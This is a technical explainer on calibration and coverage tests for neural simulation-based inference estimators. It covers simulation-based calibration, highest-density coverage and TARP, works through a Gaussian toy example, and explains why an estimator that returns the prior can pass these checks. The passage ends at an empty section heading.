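# Calibration and coverage checks for neural likelihood and posterior estimators

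## What do neural posterior and likelihood estimators learn, and when are they calibrated?

Simulation-based inference (SBI) is a family of statistical methods for finding which parameter values of a scientific model fit a set of data when the model exists only as a computer program that generates synthetic data. Cosmology, particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology all use such models. Current SBI methods train a neural network on simulated examples, then use it to assign probabilities to parameter values given real data. Calibration and coverage checks test those probabilities. Ranges that the network gives a 95% probability of containing the true value should contain it about 95% of the time, and the checks measure how often they do.

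Stellar streams are a good example. A stream forms when the Milky Way pulls a cluster of stars apart, and clumps of dark matter then disturb it. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, use a simulator that takes a value for the dark matter mass, evolves a stream over several billion years, and outputs the density of stars along it. Call the mass θ and the stream x. The prior p(θ) is the probability of each mass before anyone looks at a stream. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of a particular stream given a mass. What the astronomer wants is the posterior p(θ | x), the probability of each mass given the stream in the telescope, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

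p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x), the evidence, is the probability of the stream averaged over all masses in the prior.

The likelihood is hard to calculate. One run of the simulator produces one random stream, but not the probability of that stream. Calculating the probability would require summing over every history of random encounters that could have produced exactly that stream. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, writes this sum as an integral over all initial conditions, noise and unwanted parameters, and for many simulators it has far too many dimensions to evaluate.

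A toy problem avoids the difficulty and will serve as the running example. The parameter θ has prior N(0, 1), and the simulator draws x from N(θ, 1), where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Prior times likelihood is proportional to exp(−θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/2), and completing the square turns this into exp(−(θ − x/2)²) times a factor without θ. The exact posterior is therefore N(x/2, 1/2), and the evidence is N(0, 2). An observation of x = 2 gives a posterior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. We can compare a network's output with the exact answer in this example, which is almost never possible for a real simulator.

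### What the three networks train

The main neural methods all start by drawing N parameter values θᵢ from the prior and running the simulator on each to get xᵢ.

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) trains a network q(θ | x) that takes data as input and returns a whole probability distribution over parameters. The network is often a normalizing flow, which bends a simple distribution such as a Gaussian into a complicated one through a chain of invertible steps. Training minimises the loss

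L = −(1/N) Σ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ)

so the loss falls whenever the network puts more density on the value that really generated the data. Since the density must integrate to one, raising it there lowers it elsewhere.

The network can learn the posterior without ever being shown one. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) explain why in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*. Each θᵢ is a draw from the true posterior for its own xᵢ, and although there is only one such draw per data set, the network interpolates between many data sets. Because there is only one draw for each xᵢ, if the network memorises its training set, its estimate will collapse towards that single θᵢ and exclude the other values that fit equally well.

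With unlimited simulations the loss splits into two parts, as Thiele derives:

L = average over x of KL( p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x) ) + constant

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they coincide. A sufficiently flexible network trained on enough simulations therefore learns the exact posterior. The constant term in the loss is the average entropy of the true posteriors, roughly how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data. In the Gaussian example it is ½ log(πe), about 1.07. For the stellar streams it is unknown, so a training loss of 1.23 could come from a perfect network or a bad one. Dax and colleagues conclude that the loss is useful for comparing networks trained on the same problem and for spotting overfitting, but can't establish accuracy in absolute terms.

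In neural likelihood estimation (NLE), the network q(x | θ) takes parameters as input and returns a distribution over data. Training minimizes the loss −(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ | θᵢ). To get a posterior, the user multiplies the learned likelihood by the prior and draws samples from the product, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that visits regions of parameter space in proportion to their probability.

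Neural ratio estimation (NRE) replaces the density model with a classifier. Joeri Hermans, Volodimir Begy and Gilles Louppe developed the amortized version in *Likelihood-free MCMC with Amortized Approximate Ratio Estimators* (2019). The classifier f(θ, x) sees two sorts of input in equal numbers: matched pairs (θᵢ, xᵢ) from the simulator, and shuffled pairs (θ′ᵢ, xᵢ) whose parameter comes from some other simulation. It learns to tell them apart by minimising the cross-entropy loss

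L = −(1/N) Σ [ log f(θᵢ, xᵢ) + log(1 − f(θ′ᵢ, xᵢ)) ]

Matched pairs follow the joint distribution p(θ, x), and shuffled pairs follow p(θ)p(x). The best possible classifier outputs the share of matched pairs at each point, f = p(θ, x) / (p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)). Rearranging gives the identity behind the method:

f / (1 − f) = p(x | θ) / p(x) = p(θ | x) / p(θ)

The classifier's odds are thus the factor that multiplies the prior density of θ to give the posterior density. In the Gaussian example, a perfect classifier outputs 0.70 at x = 2 and θ = 1, so the odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. Multiplying the prior density at θ = 1 (0.242) by 2.33 gives the exact posterior density there (0.564).

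Kyle Cranmer, Johann Brehmer and Gilles Louppe point out in *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (2019) that learning the posterior directly makes every stage depend on the prior, whereas a learned likelihood or likelihood ratio lets the user change the prior later. In NRE, the evidence p(x) depends on the training prior, but it is the same for every θ and cancels when the posterior is normalised.

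All of these networks are at least partly amortized. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) uses this term, borrowed from accounting, for spreading the initial work of training a network over the later analyses that reuse it. In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) trained an NPE network on 75,000 simulations to infer the masses of two merging black holes. Each simulation produced two detector recordings of 8,192 time points. Such a network can return posterior samples for a new signal within milliseconds, with no further simulation or training. NLE and NRE also need no retraining, but sampling can take seconds or minutes per data set.

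Calibration checks nearly require this speed, because a check needs a new posterior for each of many simulated data sets. At one minute each, a thousand posteriors take about 17 hours. Sequential methods run new simulations in rounds concentrated around one observation, so their training parameters no longer come from the original prior. Thiele warns that this makes the usual calibration tests impractical.

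### Credible regions and three kinds of coverage

A credible region at level 1 − α is a set of parameter values to which a posterior gives total probability 1 − α. Many sets meet this definition, and the smallest is the highest-density region. It contains every value whose density exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the region has total probability 1 − α. If the posterior has two peaks, this region can consist of two separate pieces. In the Gaussian example, the exact 95% region is x/2 ± 1.39.

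Let C(x) be a region that has probability 1 − α under a network's approximate posterior. Its probability under the exact posterior may be quite different. Suppose that in the Gaussian example a network learns the right mean but half the right variance, and so returns N(x/2, 1/4). Its 95% region is x/2 ± 0.98, which has a probability of 83% under the exact posterior.

"How often does C(x) contain the truth?" has three different answers, depending on what one holds fixed.

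- **Expected coverage** is P(θ ∈ C(x)), with θ drawn from the prior and x then simulated from θ. Nothing is fixed.
- **Coverage at a fixed observation** x₀ is P(θ ∈ C(x₀) | x = x₀), which equals the integral of the true posterior p(θ | x₀) over the region C(x₀). The data stay put and the parameter varies.
- **Coverage at a fixed true value** θ₀ is P(θ₀ ∈ C(x) | θ = θ₀), with x simulated again and again from θ₀. The parameter stays put and the region moves with the data.

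Hermans and colleagues write expected coverage both as coverage at a fixed observation, averaged over p(x), and as coverage at a fixed true value, averaged over the prior. They note that correct expected coverage guarantees nothing about any single posterior, since errors can cancel in the average. An astronomer with one observed stream would most like to know the coverage at that observation. A particle physicist who must limit false discoveries needs correct coverage at every fixed true value, which even the exact posterior may not have. In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior's region is centred on x/2 because the prior pulls it towards zero, so it misses large true values more often than small ones.

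The phrase "conditional coverage" has two meanings in this literature. *CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos et al., 2025) uses it for coverage at a fixed observation. *Conformal Calibration of Statistical Confidence Sets* (Cabezas, Soares et al., 2024), which shares three authors with *CP4SBI*, uses it for coverage at a fixed true parameter value, as does *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* (2021). The only safe way to tell which is meant is to check what the formula conditions on.

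An estimator is calibrated, in the sense most checks use, when its expected coverage equals the stated level, whatever that level is. It is overconfident when expected coverage falls below the stated level, and conservative when expected coverage is at or above it. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) argues that overconfidence is the worse error, based on Karl Popper's view that scientific theories advance by surviving attempts to refute them. An overconfident region can lead scientists to reject a correct value, while an overly wide one only fails to reject some wrong values.

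### Calibration, informativeness and the log score

Calibration does not measure how much an estimator has learned. In the statistical literature on weather forecasting, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, distinguish calibration, a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, from sharpness, which is the concentration of the forecasts alone. One of their hypothetical forecasters issues the same long-run distribution every day, whatever the state of the atmosphere, and is calibrated in the sense relevant here. Its counterpart in SBI is a network that returns the prior for every data set.

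The log score measures both things at once. For a single test case it is −log q(θ | x), evaluated at the true θ, and lower is better. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best score on average. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) shows that this carries over to conditional distributions, so an estimator matches the exact posterior's average score only if it agrees with that posterior for almost every x. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign, so higher is better there. The NPE loss is the average log score on the training set.

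For the Gaussian example one can work out all the numbers by hand.

| Estimator | Expected coverage of its 95% region | Average log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, N(x/2, 1/2) | 95% | 1.07 |
| Too narrow, N(x/2, 1/4) | 83% | 1.23 |
| Prior, N(0, 1) | 95% | 1.42 |

The overconfident network beats the perfectly calibrated prior on log score because what it has learned about the centre improves the score more than its narrowness worsens it. A network can therefore have the better log score even though its 95% regions miss the true value one time in six. Coverage alone can't separate the first row from the third, so one needs both numbers. Even then, the perfect estimator's score of 1.07 is known here only because this is a toy problem.

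### Why the checks come from outside

Thiele cites the "black-box character of neural networks" as the reason SBI needs tests beyond those of ordinary statistical analysis, and it's true that nobody can read a posterior off a large set of weights. But I think we would need such tests even if we understood the weights completely, because whether a stated 95% is correct depends on the true posterior, which comes from the simulator and the prior. The weights determine only what the network returns, so we would still have to compare that with the simulator.

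What the simulator does provide is an unlimited supply of cases with known answers, limited only by computing time. A tester draws θᵢ from the prior, simulates xᵢ, hands only xᵢ to the network, and looks at whether θᵢ falls inside C(xᵢ). Over n fresh cases, the fraction that do,

(1/n) Σ 1[ θᵢ ∈ C(xᵢ) ]

estimates the expected coverage, where 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. Simulation-based calibration, a close relative, records the rank of the true value among draws from the network's posterior. Neither procedure requires the true posterior or any knowledge of the network's insides. Both take the simulator as a correct description of the world, and Dax and colleagues stress that nearly all such tests are necessary conditions for accurate inference and not sufficient ones.

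## How do simulation-based calibration and expected-coverage tests work?

Counting how often a region contains the true value tests one stated level, such as 95%. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) covers every level in one run, because it uses the true value's rank. The procedure took its present form in 2018, when Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set it out for any method that can produce posterior samples. For one parameter it runs as follows:

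1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ* to get data x.
3. Give x to the estimator and draw M independent samples θ₁, …, θ_M from q(θ | x).
4. Record the rank r, which is the number of samples smaller than θ*. It lies between 0 and M.
5. Repeat n times with fresh draws, and check whether the n ranks spread evenly over the M + 1 possible values.

With M = 99 posterior draws, there are 100 possible ranks, and an exact posterior produces each 1% of the time. If the model has several parameters, the tester computes a separate rank for each.

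A single case proves very little, as Talts and colleagues show with the Gaussian toy problem. Suppose the true value is 0 and the simulator produces x = 2.1. The exact posterior is N(1.05, 0.5), so the truth lies about 1.5 standard deviations from its centre. If a programmer mistakenly sets both variances in the model to 10, the faulty program returns N(1.05, 5). The truth is then less than half a standard deviation from the centre, so anyone judging by this case alone would prefer the faulty program.

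### Why an exact posterior gives uniform ranks

The simulator produces pairs (θ*, x) with joint density p(θ*) p(x | θ*), which equals p(x) p(θ* | x) by Bayes' rule. We can therefore treat each pair as if x were drawn first and θ* were then drawn from the true posterior for that x. This equivalence is central to the argument in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023).

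If the estimator is exact, its samples are also independent draws from p(θ | x). Once x is fixed, the true value and the M samples are M + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and nothing distinguishes θ* from the others. Every position in the sorted list is equally likely, so

P(r = k | x) = 1/(M + 1) for k = 0, 1, …, M

Since this holds for each x, it also holds on average over x. Ties can occur when the parameter is discrete. Modrák and colleagues break them by choosing the rank at random among the tied positions.

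Talts and colleagues get to the same result through an integral, which is useful because it also covers estimators that are wrong. Let u be the probability that q(θ | x) gives to values below θ*. Each sample falls below θ* with probability u, so for a given u the rank follows a binomial distribution. When q is exact, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and

P(r = k) = ∫₀¹ C(M, k) uᵏ (1 − u)ᴹ⁻ᵏ du = 1/(M + 1)

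where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of M. When q is wrong, u usually has some other distribution, and the ranks take on its shape, slightly blurred because M is finite.

Many papers, including the one by Talts and colleagues, motivate SBC with a different fact: averaging the exact posteriors over simulated data sets gives back the prior. Modrák and colleagues show that this condition is separate from the one SBC tests by constructing estimators that satisfy either condition but not the other. In the toy problem, an estimator with the wrong sign returns N(−x/2, 1/2). Its posteriors average over x to exactly the prior, N(0, 1), so it would pass a check on the average. But because its centre has the wrong sign, its 95% interval contains the true value only 62% of the time, and the ranks pile up at both ends. The proof that the ranks are uniform requires the true value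 and the samples to have the same distribution *given x*.

### From posterior quantiles to ranks

The idea predates neural SBI. Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed it in 2006, in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, to find errors in statistical software. They used u itself, the posterior quantile of the true value, and estimated it by the fraction of samples below θ*. They then converted each fraction to a z-score with the inverse normal distribution function and ran a χ² test on the z-scores.

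The conversion fails when a fraction computed from M samples equals exactly 0 or 1, because its z-score is then infinite. For a flawless program this happens in 2 out of every M + 1 cases on average, so 1,000 test cases with 100 samples each would yield about 20 infinite z-scores. *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes the 2006 result as "not actually applicable for sample-based inference" because it assumes exact quantiles. When Talts and colleagues applied the old procedure to a linear regression in Stan, the histogram deviated strongly from uniform, even though Stan handles such regressions very accurately. Whole-number ranks avoid the problem because their distribution under an exact posterior is known for any M.

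Correlation between samples is a second difficulty, and using ranks doesn't remove it. Successive states of a Markov chain resemble each other, so too many of them land on the same side of θ*, and the histogram gets spikes at both ends even if the chain explores the right posterior. Testers usually correct for this by thinning the chain. They estimate how many independent samples it is equivalent to and keep only about that many, evenly spaced. NLE and NRE need thinning when they rely on MCMC, as they usually do, but NPE with a normalizing flow doesn't because it draws independent samples.

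### Reading the histogram

The shape of a rank histogram gives some indication of what is wrong. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value lies outside the bulk of the samples too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the true value ranks near the middle too often, and the histogram has a central hump. A slope means the posteriors are shifted. If the samples are too high, the true value ranks too low, and the histogram slopes downward.

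The table shows how large these effects are in the toy problem. It gives the share of ranks, for large M, that fall in the lowest tenth, the middle fifth and the highest tenth of the range.

| Estimator | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
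| Centre too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | 18% | 4% |

Real failures produce the same patterns. Talts and colleagues ran SBC on a hierarchical model of the effects of a training course in eight schools. One parameter measures how much the schools differ, and in the model's standard form, the posterior narrows like a funnel where that parameter is small. The Markov chain rarely enters the narrow part, so the sampled values of the parameter are too large and the true values rank too low. Talts and colleagues then rewrote the model in an equivalent form without the funnel, and the ranks were uniform.

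But a bad histogram doesn't show where the fault is. In another of their experiments, the computation was accurate, but the simulated regression slopes came from a prior with standard deviation 10 while the fitted model assumed 1. The rank histogram was still U-shaped. In SBI, a tester can make the same mistake by drawing test parameters from a different prior than the one used in training. Modrák and colleagues describe SBC as a test of whether the simulator, the model and the algorithm agree with one another, so a failure means only that at least one of the three is inconsistent with the others.

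### Testing uniformity with cumulative curves

Some unevenness is inevitable with a finite number of ranks, so the tester has to decide how much to accept. Talts and colleagues draw a grey band across the histogram that should contain 99% of the bars. They recommend about 20 test cases per bar, which means grouping neighbouring ranks when n is small. The number of bars can change the result. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) plots the same random sample of 250 values with 20 bars and with 50. All the bars stay within their 95% ranges in the first plot, but some fall outside them in the second.

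Their alternative needs no bars. Divide each rank by M to get a number uⱼ between 0 and 1, and for each point z on that scale compute the fraction of cases at or below it:

F(z) = (1/n) Σ 1[ uⱼ ≤ z ]

The empirical cumulative distribution function F(z) is the fraction of the n normalized ranks that are at or below z. If the ranks are uniform, F(z) should be close to z, and at suitably chosen points the count n F(z) follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability z. This gives a 95% range for F(z) at any single one of those points. But because the curve has many points, it will often leave the 95% range somewhere even when the ranks are uniform.

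Säilynoja and colleagues therefore widen the ranges until 95% of curves from uniform samples stay inside at every point. They simulate many sets of n uniform numbers. For each set, they calculate how probable the curve's deviation would be at each point alone, and keep the smallest probability. The cutoff γ is the 5th percentile of these smallest probabilities, and the band at each z is the central binomial range that leaves out a total probability of γ. They also derive a faster method that calculates the probability of staying inside the band directly.

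Deviations are easier to see in a plot of F(z) − z, which subtracts the diagonal. For the toy estimator with half the correct standard deviation, this difference rises to +0.16 near z = 0.09, crosses zero in the middle, falls to −0.16 near z = 0.91 and returns to zero. With n = 250, the peak is about nine standard errors high. Shapes in this plot have different meanings than they do in a histogram. A U in the difference plot comes from true values that rank too high, so it points to a shift rather than to narrow posteriors.

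Cumulative curves can be more sensitive than histograms. Talts and colleagues tested the fast approximation method INLA on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, using 1,000 simulated surveys. All the histogram bars stayed within the grey band, but the cumulative curve left its own band at low ranks. In trials with 100 values each, Säilynoja and colleagues found that their band rejected non-uniform samples about as often as specialised tests did, but somewhat less often when the values clustered around the middle. Underconfident estimators produce this clustering, and underconfidence is usually less harmful than overconfidence.

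### Highest-density coverage

Ranking one parameter at a time can miss errors in how parameters vary together. Modrák and colleagues took a model with two unknown means whose correlation is 0.8 and used SBC to check a posterior with the right distribution for each mean but no correlation between them. Both means passed, but their sum, difference and product failed, as did the likelihood.

Highest-density coverage is measured over all the parameters jointly. For each test case, Hermans and colleagues evaluate q(θ | x) at every point on a grid and normalise the values to sum to one. They then find the density threshold above which the points have total probability 1 − α, and check whether the density at the true parameter value exceeds it. The expected coverage at level 1 − α is the share of test cases in which it does. With 100 grid points per axis, two parameters need 10,000 density evaluations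 per test case and five need 10 billion. Hermans and colleagues kept to problems with at most three parameters.

There is a shortcut that uses samples instead of a grid. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, start from the fact that the true value itself defines a highest-density region, namely all parameter values with at least its density. The procedure for each test case is:

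1. Draw M samples from q(θ | x).
2. Compute the density q at each sample and at θ*.
3. Record v, the fraction of samples whose density is higher than that of θ*. This estimates the probability of the region that θ* defines.

The true value lies inside the 1 − α region when v ≤ 1 − α, so the share of test cases with v ≤ 1 − α estimates the expected coverage. One run gives the whole curve of coverage against stated level. (The printed algorithm counts samples of *lower* density, which would make an overconfident estimator look conservative.)

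This expected-coverage test is SBC with f(θ, x) = q(θ | x) as the test quantity, the number used to rank the true value among the samples, and with ranks counted from the top. The uniformity proof still holds because, once x is fixed, f is a fixed function of θ, and applying it to M + 1 independent draws from one distribution gives M + 1 independent draws from another. Talts and colleagues stated the theorem for functions of θ alone, and Modrák and colleagues extended it to functions of θ and x, which this test needs. The coverage curve is the cumulative curve of the v's, so the bands of Säilynoja and colleagues also apply to it.

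Modrák and colleagues also prove that applying an increasing function to the test quantity doesn't change the result, even if the function differs for each x. This helps users of NLE and NRE, who usually know the posterior density only up to a constant. The constant is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect the order.

For the toy problem the calculation is short. An estimator with half the correct standard deviation returns N(x/2, 1/8), and its 95% region is x/2 ± 1.96 × 0.354, or x/2 ± 0.69. In units of the exact posterior's standard deviation, 0.69 is 0.98. A normal variable falls within 0.98 standard deviations of its mean 67% of the time. This is the coverage for every x, so the expected coverage is 67% too. At other levels the estimator does no better:

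| Stated level | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected coverage | 26% | 59% | 67% | 80% |

A coverage curve shows whether an estimator's posteriors are too narrow or too wide, because it falls below the diagonal for overconfident estimators and above it for conservative ones. The score of a classifier trained to tell the estimator's samples from those of the true posterior may not distinguish these errors. Hermans and colleagues give an example in which an overconfident and a conservative approximation both score 0.7. However, a coverage curve doesn't show the direction of a shift. The toy estimator whose centre is half a standard deviation too high has 92% coverage at the 95% level, which looks like mild overconfidence, but the slope of its SBC histogram shows the direction of the shift.

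### TARP

Some generative models can produce posterior samples but offer no convenient way to compute their density. Generative adversarial networks are one example, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into a sample step by step, are another. Lemos and colleagues designed TARP, short for Tests of Accuracy with Random Points, for such models. It replaces density with distance:

1. Rescale all parameters to a common range, such as 0 to 1, so that no single one dominates the distance.
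2. Draw θ* from the prior, simulate x, and draw M samples from q(θ | x).
3. Pick a reference point θᵣ at random. Its distribution may depend on x.
4. Record f, the fraction of samples that are closer to θᵣ than θ* is.
5. Repeat for n test cases. For each level 1 − α, compute the share of cases with f < 1 − α and plot it against 1 − α.

The tested region is a ball around θᵣ, just large enough to have probability 1 − α under the estimator. If the posterior is exact, f is uniform and the plot follows the diagonal. The proof is the same as before, with distance to θᵣ as the test quantity. If θᵣ depends on x, TARP can detect an estimator that merely returns the prior, which the other two tests miss in their usual forms.

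TARP curves look different from highest-density curves. When a posterior is too narrow, its samples all lie at nearly the same distance from θᵣ, and the true value tends to be either closer or farther than almost all of them. The fraction f is then too often near 0 or 1. If the reference point in the toy problem lies far below every plausible value, ranking by distance is the same as ranking by θ. In that case, for the estimator with half the correct standard deviation, the 5% region contains the truth 21% of the time and the 95% region contains it 79% of the time. The curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, so a reader who looked only at the left half could mistake the estimator for a conservative one.

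Lemos and colleagues tested TARP on gravitational lensing, in which the mass of one galaxy distorts the image of another behind it. The task was to recover the undistorted image, whose 16 × 16 pixels are the 256 parameters. They kept the problem simple enough to draw exact posterior samples and compared these with samples from a diffusion method with a known, subtle bias. With 500 simulations and 1,000 samples for each, the coverage curve for the exact samples followed the diagonal, while the curve for the biased samples visibly departed from it. They consider highest-density tests intractable at this size. They also built a Gaussian example in which the bias depends on the true value in a way that makes highest-density coverage perfect, and TARP still detected the bias.

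### What each test needs, and what it costs

Thiele explains what the tests have in common by imagining that the true parameter is hidden among the posterior samples. If the posterior is perfect, no strategy for picking out the true parameter can beat chance. Every strategy amounts to sorting the candidates and choosing a fixed position, and the tests differ in how they sort.

| Test | What the estimator must supply | Parameters | Sign of overconfidence |
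|---|---|---|---|
| SBC on parameters | Samples | One at a time | U-shaped histogram |
| Highest-density coverage, grid | Density at every grid point | Jointly, about three at most | Curve below the diagonal |
| Highest-density coverage, samples | Samples, and density up to a factor that depends only on x | Jointly | Curve below the diagonal |
| TARP | Samples | Jointly; 256 in the lensing test | Curve above the diagonal at low levels, below it at high levels |

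Testing an amortized estimator requires n new simulations and M samples for each, and all sample-based tests can reuse the same simulations and samples. Estimators that must be retrained for each observation also need a training run for every test case. Hermans and colleagues used 300 test cases for such methods, which took months on fairly simple problems. For amortized methods, they could evaluate 100,000 cases in a few hours to a few days. On average, the full evaluation took about 200 CPU days for an amortized method and 2,800 for a non-amortized one.

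The gap in computing time between testing amortized and non-amortized methods gets much wider with slow simulators. One stellar stream takes about 39 seconds to simulate on a single processor core, so testing an amortized network on 5,000 fresh streams needs a little over two days of simulation. Repeating a non-amortized analysis 300 times, with the study's maximum of 131,072 simulations each, would need about 49 years. Hermans and colleagues marked this combination as computationally prohibitive and left it out. The work divides easily among many processors, and Talts and colleagues note that even a few test cases will expose gross errors.

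A coverage test of an amortized method checks the same network that will later analyse the telescope's data. A non-amortized method trains a new network for every test case, so its coverage figure describes the training procedure, as Hermans and colleagues point out. The network trained on the real observation could be better or worse than the average of the 300 tested.

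## Why can an estimator that ignores the data pass?

An estimator that returns the prior for every data set, q(θ | x) = p(θ), has perfect expected coverage at every level. Its credible region C never changes, because x plays no part in it, and by definition C has prior probability 1 − α. The true values in the test also come from the prior, so

P(θ ∈ C) = ∫_C p(θ) dθ = 1 − α

Lemos and colleagues give this proof for highest-density regions, but it holds for regions of any shape. SBC has the same weakness. If the estimator samples from the prior, the true value and the M samples are M + 1 independent draws from the prior, so the ranks are uniform for every test quantity that depends only on the parameters. An astronomer could replace the stellar-stream network with a program that draws dark matter masses from the prior, and the program would pass both checks. The same goes for an estimator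 that always reports the prior probabilities of a set of competing theories.

### How the errors cancel

In the Gaussian example, the prior's 95% interval is −1.96 to 1.96. Since the exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2), we can work out the interval's true posterior probability for any observation:

| Observation x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of the prior's 95% interval | 99% | 98% | 91% | 74% | 48% |

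The interval has more than 95% probability when x is within about 1.59 of zero, which happens in 74% of simulated data sets. Its coverage averages 98.4% in those data sets and 85.4% in the other 26%, and the weighted average is exactly 95%.

The prior's interval is safe but too wide for typical data, whereas at x = 3 it is badly overconfident. Scientists often care most about surprising observations like this one.

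The ranks' deviations from uniformity cancel in the same way. The true value lies in the upper half of the prior draws 75% of the time when x is positive and 25% of the time when x is negative, but a histogram of all the ranks is flat.

Modrák and colleagues prove that a wrong estimator can pass only if its errors cancel across data sets. If the ranks of a test quantity are uniform overall but its posterior distribution is wrong, the ranks must be non-uniform within some subset of data sets. A tester could therefore split the simulations by some feature of the data and check each part separately, but they found this mostly impractical because each part has fewer simulations and the number of tests grows.

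A better option is to change the test quantity so that the errors add up. In the Gaussian example, we can rank by θ when x is positive and by −θ when x is negative. An exact posterior still gives uniform ranks. For the estimator that returns the prior, the true value lands in the upper half 75% of the time whatever the sign of x, so a single test can use every simulation.

### Estimators that use part of the data

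Returning the prior is the extreme case of ignoring information in the data. Let t(x) be any reduced version of the data, such as a summary statistic or the first half of a recording. Modrák and colleagues show that an estimator returning the correct posterior given t(x), p(θ | t(x)), passes SBC for every test quantity that depends on the data only through t(x). If t(x) is constant, this posterior is the prior.

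Suppose the Gaussian simulator produces two independent measurements, x₁ and x₂, each from N(θ, 1). The exact posterior is N((x₁ + x₂)/3, 1/3). An estimator that ignores x₂ returns N(x₁/2, 1/2), whose standard deviation is about 22% larger. It has perfect expected coverage because it is the exact posterior given x₁ alone.

I think partial information loss matters more for neural estimators than the extreme case of ignoring the data entirely, because training leads directly to partial loss. If a network first compresses the data into t(x) and the compression loses information, the NPE loss is lowest when the network returns p(θ | t(x)). More training then gives a well-calibrated posterior that is wider than it needs to be but still passes coverage checks. At least one estimator in cosmology has passed such checks while losing information.

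### A test quantity that exposes any error

For a long time, many papers stated that SBC could never detect an estimator that returns the prior. Modrák and colleagues trace this belief to the habit of using only test quantities that ignore the data. Once the quantity may depend on x, there is always one that exposes a wrong estimator, namely the density ratio

g(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / q(θ | x)

The ratio is large where the estimator gives too little probability. True values come from p, so they land in those places more often than the estimator's samples do. To see that this holds at every threshold s, compare the probability that g ≤ s under q and under p:

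P_q(g ≤ s) − P_p(g ≤ s) = ∫_{g ≤ s} q(θ | x) (1 − g) dθ

For s ≤ 1, the integrand is never negative. For s > 1, the same difference equals the integral of q(θ | x)(g − 1) over the region where g > s, which isn't negative either. The true value therefore ranks too high, if anything, for every x, so errors from different data sets can't cancel. This means SBC with g passes only if the two posteriors agree almost everywhere.

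Computing g requires the correct posterior, so Modrák and colleagues suggest using the likelihood p(x | θ) instead. When the estimator returns the prior, ranking by the likelihood gives the same order as ranking by g, because g = p(θ | x)/p(θ) = p(x | θ)/p(x) and p(x) is the same for every θ. In the Gaussian example, the true value has a higher likelihood than a random prior draw 70% of the time, instead of the 50% that an exact posterior would give.

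### How many simulations it takes

Modrák and colleagues measured how quickly SBC detects ignored data, using their model with two correlated means and several data points that each measure both means. They added simulations one at a time and recorded when the ranks left the 5% band for uniformity. The table gives the results for the joint likelihood of all the data. I calculated the widths from their formula for the exact posterior.

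| Data the estimator ignores | Width relative to the exact posterior | Result for the joint likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 points | 2 times | Large discrepancies after a handful of simulations |
| 1 point of 3 | 1.15 times | Reliable detection after about 20 simulations |
| 1 point of 20 | 1.02 times | Discrepancy still small after 1,000 simulations |

In the first case, the two means and their sum, difference and product all passed, as the theory predicts. The checks barely detect the error in the last case because the estimator is nearly right, and a posterior 2% too wide would be harmless for many purposes. But the cause could be a programming error that would matter more on other data.

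Checking the likelihood of the ignored point alone exposed the error fairly quickly, even with 20 data points. But this only helps a tester who suspects that particular point. When the estimator ignored the first of three points, a check on the likelihood of the second missed the error.

The joint likelihood can also be slow to reveal an error. In an example from a user forum, one of the proposed formulas for sampling four ordered proportions that sum to one had an exponent that was off by one. Testing the smallest proportion or the prior density revealed the error quickly, while testing the likelihood took much longer. Modrák and colleagues also built an artificial estimator whose errors for positive and negative data cancelled exactly. Testing the absolute value of a parameter exposed the problem at once, while testing the joint likelihood took many more simulations. They recommend testing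 the individual parameters and the joint likelihood by default, plus a few quantities chosen for the problem. Each extra quantity adds another chance of a false alarm.

### When the likelihood is not available

Users of SBI usually can't compute the likelihood, so they need another test quantity. The estimator's own density q(θ | x), which the highest-density coverage test already uses, can't show that an estimator ignores data. If the estimator returns the prior, then q(θ | x) = p(θ), which doesn't depend on x. More generally, if an estimator uses only t(x), its density depends on the data only through t(x), so the theorem about partial data applies and the estimator passes.

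A learned likelihood or ratio has the same problem if it comes from the network under test. An NRE classifier that has learned nothing gives a ratio of 1 for every θ. All the candidates then tie, and breaking the ties at random makes the ranks uniform.

However, it can help to train a second network, a ratio estimator, on other simulations and rank by its output. The exact posterior passes with any test quantity, so if this network is poor, the test will miss errors but won't produce more false alarms.

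### What TARP needs

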